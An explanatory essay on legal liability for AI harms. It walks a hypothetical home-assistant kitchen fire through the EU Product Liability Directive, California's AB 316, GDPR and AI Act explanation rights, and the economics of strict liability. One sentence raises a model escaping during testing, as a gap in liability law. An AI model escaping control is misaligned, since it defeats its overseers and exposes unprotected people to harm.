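A directive binds governments rather than companies. If a country misses the deadline for writing the Directive into national law, an injured person there generally can't use it directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

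### A claim for a kitchen fire

Suppose a Spanish company starts selling a home assistant in January 2027, an AI agent that controls heating and kitchen appliances. The company rents the underlying model from a provider. A customer, Marta, tells the assistant to warm the flat before she gets home. It turns on the hob instead. A chopping board catches fire, and Marta burns her hand putting it out. When the company replays her request, the assistant makes the same mistake in 4 of 1,000 attempts, and nobody can explain why.

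| Marta's loss | Amount | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment and lost wages | €3,200 | Yes, they follow from a personal injury |
| Kitchen units and walls | €9,000 | Yes, as damage to property |
| Hotel while workers clean the flat | €600 | Yes, it follows from the damage to property |
| Recovering family photos from a burnt drive | €350 | Yes, as private data |
| Laptop used only for work | €1,400 | No, purely professional property |
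| The assistant's control unit | €250 | No, the defective product itself |

Marta can claim the €13,150 that the Directive covers from the company whose brand is on the assistant. If the model is defective, she can also claim from its provider, as the maker of a component. If that provider is outside the European Union, she can claim from its importer or official representative. Any liable party may have to pay her the full amount, and terms of service cannot remove her right to claim.

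Marta gives the court the app's history, the fire brigade's report and her bills. If these make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include logs, test results and earlier complaints. The court can make the company compile scattered records into a new document that she can understand. It can also restrict who sees trade secrets.

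Marta must then prove that the assistant was defective. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if she shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. It also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. The European Union gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A hob that comes on when someone asks for heating is arguably just as obvious a malfunction, and if the court agrees, Marta does not have to prove anything about the model.

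Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage. For example, fire is a typical result of switching on a hob in an empty flat.

If the company persuades the court that the malfunction was not obvious because "warm the flat" was a vague instruction, Marta can still rely on a presumption for technically difficult cases. It applies if proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult for her despite the disclosed evidence, and she shows that what she can't prove is likely. This standard is considerably lower than the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. She does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its workings make her case harder to prove. The replays help her because they show that the failure recurs, even though they don't reveal its cause.

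The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a wiring fault turned on the hob. It can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is in software it still controls.

Another defence is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what this company happened to know. Being unable to trace the cause isn't enough for this defence, because it concerns whether the defect was discoverable. With a failure rate of 0.4%, 1,000 test requests would have had a 98% chance of exposing the problem:

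1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

The company would have a better argument if the failure were rarer or happened only after an unusual request. Member states may restrict this defence or keep existing laws that exclude it, so the result could differ between countries.

The court may reduce Marta's award if she was careless in leaving a chopping board on the hob, but not because someone else, such as the hob's maker, also contributed to the fire.

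### Harms that the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If the assistant had ordered €2,000 of unwanted groceries instead of starting a fire, Marta would have no claim under these rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand, and notes that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear losses caused by an agent.

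Chatbots that only give advice are a harder case, because under the Directive software is a product but information is not. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. The company could argue that the harm came from information, as it would from a mistake in an e-book. The victim could reply that the defect was in the software that generated the answer. The victim's argument seems stronger, since nobody wrote the answer in advance, but the Directive does not settle the point.

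Marta could still claim her uncovered losses under national contract and negligence laws. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's record of its progress, *AI liability directive*. People with such claims must therefore rely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

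Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

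Both arguments are incomplete. The law already makes the manufacturer pay when a charger explodes, and the new Directive will do the same when an AI system causes a kitchen fire. The AI Act relies on regulators and fines, and fines do not compensate the person harmed.

A new law would matter more for financial losses and for harm during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that lawmakers were concerned that AI companies' experiments could harm people and businesses that are not fully protected. The Product Liability Directive would often not help those harmed. A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which may be true of a model that escapes during a test.

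### California's ban on one excuse

California has removed one defence. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (enacted by AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers everyone from the model's developer to the business that deploys it, so a California court would reject Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

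In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, calls AB 316 "a simple but powerful guardrail" and mentions cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm. The law is simple in that it creates no new liability, no presumption and no duty to disclose evidence. A person who sues for negligence must still prove a lack of ordinary care, as the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) explains in its analysis of existing law.

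Defendants also keep their other defences and can offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much others were at fault. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this.

Foreseeability brings back some of the difficulty that AB 316 seems to remove. If Marta lived in California and sued for negligence, the company could not blame the assistant's autonomy, but it could argue that no careful developer would have expected a request for heat to turn on a hob. That argument is about what developers knew and tested, so Marta's lawyer can challenge it with test results and earlier complaints. The argument that AB 316 rules out, that the machine acted alone, would have drawn attention away from the company's conduct.

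### The right to an explanation

Some people want an explanation as well as, or instead of, money. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which summarizes the court's judgment in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, explains what this requires.

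An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. If Dun & Bradstreet believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much the customer could see.

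The Court suggested telling people how different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a bank requires a score of 600 and an applicant scores 580. The bank could tell her that an extra €200 of monthly income would have raised her score to 604, or that one fewer missed payment would have raised it to 612. If her record lists a missed payment by mistake, she would then know to dispute it.

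A bank can test how a change in the applicant's data would affect the result by running the system again with one figure changed. Influence scores address a similar question about the training data. Describing the principles that a large language model actually applied is much harder, because nobody can identify them by inspecting its parameters. A bank that wants to meet the Court's standard may do better with a simpler scoring model.

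The GDPR right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An automatic loan refusal would qualify, but a false statement about an early repayment fee probably would not. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the lender may argue that it was not automated. That argument has limits. Dun & Bradstreet owed the Austrian customer an explanation even though it only supplied the assessment and the phone company made the refusal.

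Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a high-risk system, in areas such as credit, hiring and education. The person affected can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so a borrower in the European Union could ask for an explanation even if an officer had approved the refusal.

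It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which deals with systems already in use. But an amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed several parts of Chapter III, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from a privacy think tank, lists 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the postponed rules on systems used in credit or hiring.

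The amendments did not change Article 86, so it formally applies now. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation before then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to an annex's list of uses, which includes credit scoring. It would be unwise to rely on the right to an explanation until a court decides.

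Even after that date, the Act may not cover older systems. The amended text in *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the regulation, applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Do these rights reach the training data?

| Law | What a person can get | Could it reach the training data? |
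|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation, and evidence to support a plausible claim | Yes, if a court finds this necessary and proportionate |
| AB 316 | A lawsuit without the autonomy defence | No |
| GDPR | An account of how a decision used her data | Only data about herself |
| Article 86 | An account of the system's role in a decision | No |

Marta has the best chance of seeing training data, but that chance is still small. The Spanish company can disclose only what it has, and the model's provider holds the pretraining data. The Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so Marta would have to sue the provider as well, unless national law lets her get the data from a third party. The court should also refuse broad searches for information that may not be relevant. It might order the company to hand over fine-tuning examples that mention hobs, but it is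 very unlikely to order disclosure of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

She could do little with the data unless she also had the model and the computing power to test it. Even an expert with full access might find no document whose removal made a difference, because single items tend to matter less as a training set grows, an effect called attribution decay. Since she can win under the Directive without this evidence, her lawyer would do better to ask for test results.

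Under the GDPR, people can also ask a company what personal data it holds about them and what it uses the data for. A customer could use this to find out whether the lender had fine-tuned its assistant on her old conversations, but not how much effect they had. California requires developers to publish documentation about the data they used to train generative AI. Like the public summaries in Europe, this documentation describes the training data as a whole and can't be used to explain a particular output.

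Regulators can go further. For many systems whose provider also built the underlying model, the 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office inspect data on the provider's premises and order the provider to give access to the system, explain it, and keep relevant records. The office can act on complaints, so a person misled by one of these systems could prompt an investigation that reaches the training data. She would not see the data herself or receive compensation through the investigation.

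### Who should pay when nobody knows the cause?

If nobody can find out why an AI system failed, the injured person usually bears the loss under an ordinary fault-based rule, because they cannot prove what the company did wrong. Strict liability with presumptions shifts much of that loss to the company.

The company is usually better able than the user to bear the cost of an injury. Suppose a million people buy the home assistant and it injures 50 of them, at an average cost of €10,000. Under a fault-based rule, many of the 50 would pay for their own injuries. If the company pays, the total is €500,000, or 50 cents per customer, which it can add to the price or insure against. Unlike Marta, the company can also test the assistant, block it from controlling hobs, or stop selling it.

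The rules also affect whether companies keep records. Imagine that the company receives 100 claims a year, each for €10,000, and that its product really was at fault in 70 of them. Good records would cost €200,000 a year. They would help honest claimants prove their cases and help the company defeat the other 30. The number of claims it loses might then look like this:

| Rule | Claims lost without records | Total cost | Claims lost with records | Total cost including records |
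|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove fault | 10 | €100,000 | 40 | €600,000 |
| Claimant must prove a defect | 30 | €300,000 | 70 | €900,000 |
| Court presumes a defect when records are missing | 100 | €1,000,000 | 70 | €900,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show why strict liability alone may not improve record-keeping. As long as the claimant has to prove the defect, a company can save money by keeping poorer records. Good records pay for themselves only under the presumption.

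The Directive creates this incentive only in part. A company must disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes logs it never kept. The European Union closes some of this gap by presuming a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires. But it has postponed the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems, and many products, perhaps including a home assistant, will not count as high-risk. For those products, the claimant must rely on the presumption for difficult cases. Lawmakers who want better records should require logging directly.

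Presumptions also make companies pay for some harm they did not cause. Suppose the evidence in each of 100 claims makes it 60% likely that the product was responsible. Courts that require 90% certainty will reject all 100 claims, about 60 of them wrongly. Courts that require only that the product was likely responsible will accept all 100, about 40 of them wrongly. The lower standard produces fewer mistakes here, but companies pay for them. Companies can reduce these mistakes by producing better evidence, which is a good reason to place the risk on them.

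A more basic objection is that strict liability punishes developers who did nothing wrong. A developer might test a system as thoroughly as anyone could and still have to pay when it fails. Defenders can answer that compensation isn't punishment. An order to pay Marta doesn't mean that anyone behaved badly, any more than an insurer's payment does. The company chose to sell an unpredictable system and keeps the profits, so it is fair for it to pay for the accidents too. The Directive also softens the rule by requiring a defect and excusing defects that nobody could have discovered.

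The objection is stronger for products that prevent more harm than they cause. If the assistant prevents 300 kitchen fires a year by switching off forgotten hobs and starts 50, the company pays for the 50 and earns little from the 300. It might withdraw a product that makes people safer. Courts can take some account of this when they decide how much safety the public may expect, but people whose home burns down because of the assistant suffer the same loss however many other fires it prevented. A fault-based rule would give the company more protection but leave the people in those 50 homes with less.

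Small companies in the middle of the supply chain have the best grounds for complaint. The Spanish company has paid Marta €13,150 for a failure that may have begun in a model it did not train and cannot inspect. It can try to recover the money from the model's provider, but the Directive leaves that claim to national law, and its presumptions protect only injured people. The company may therefore have to prove that the model was defective and caused the fire, which Marta did not have to do. It can protect itself only by agreeing in its contract with the provider, before the first sale, who pays for failures that neither of them can explain.
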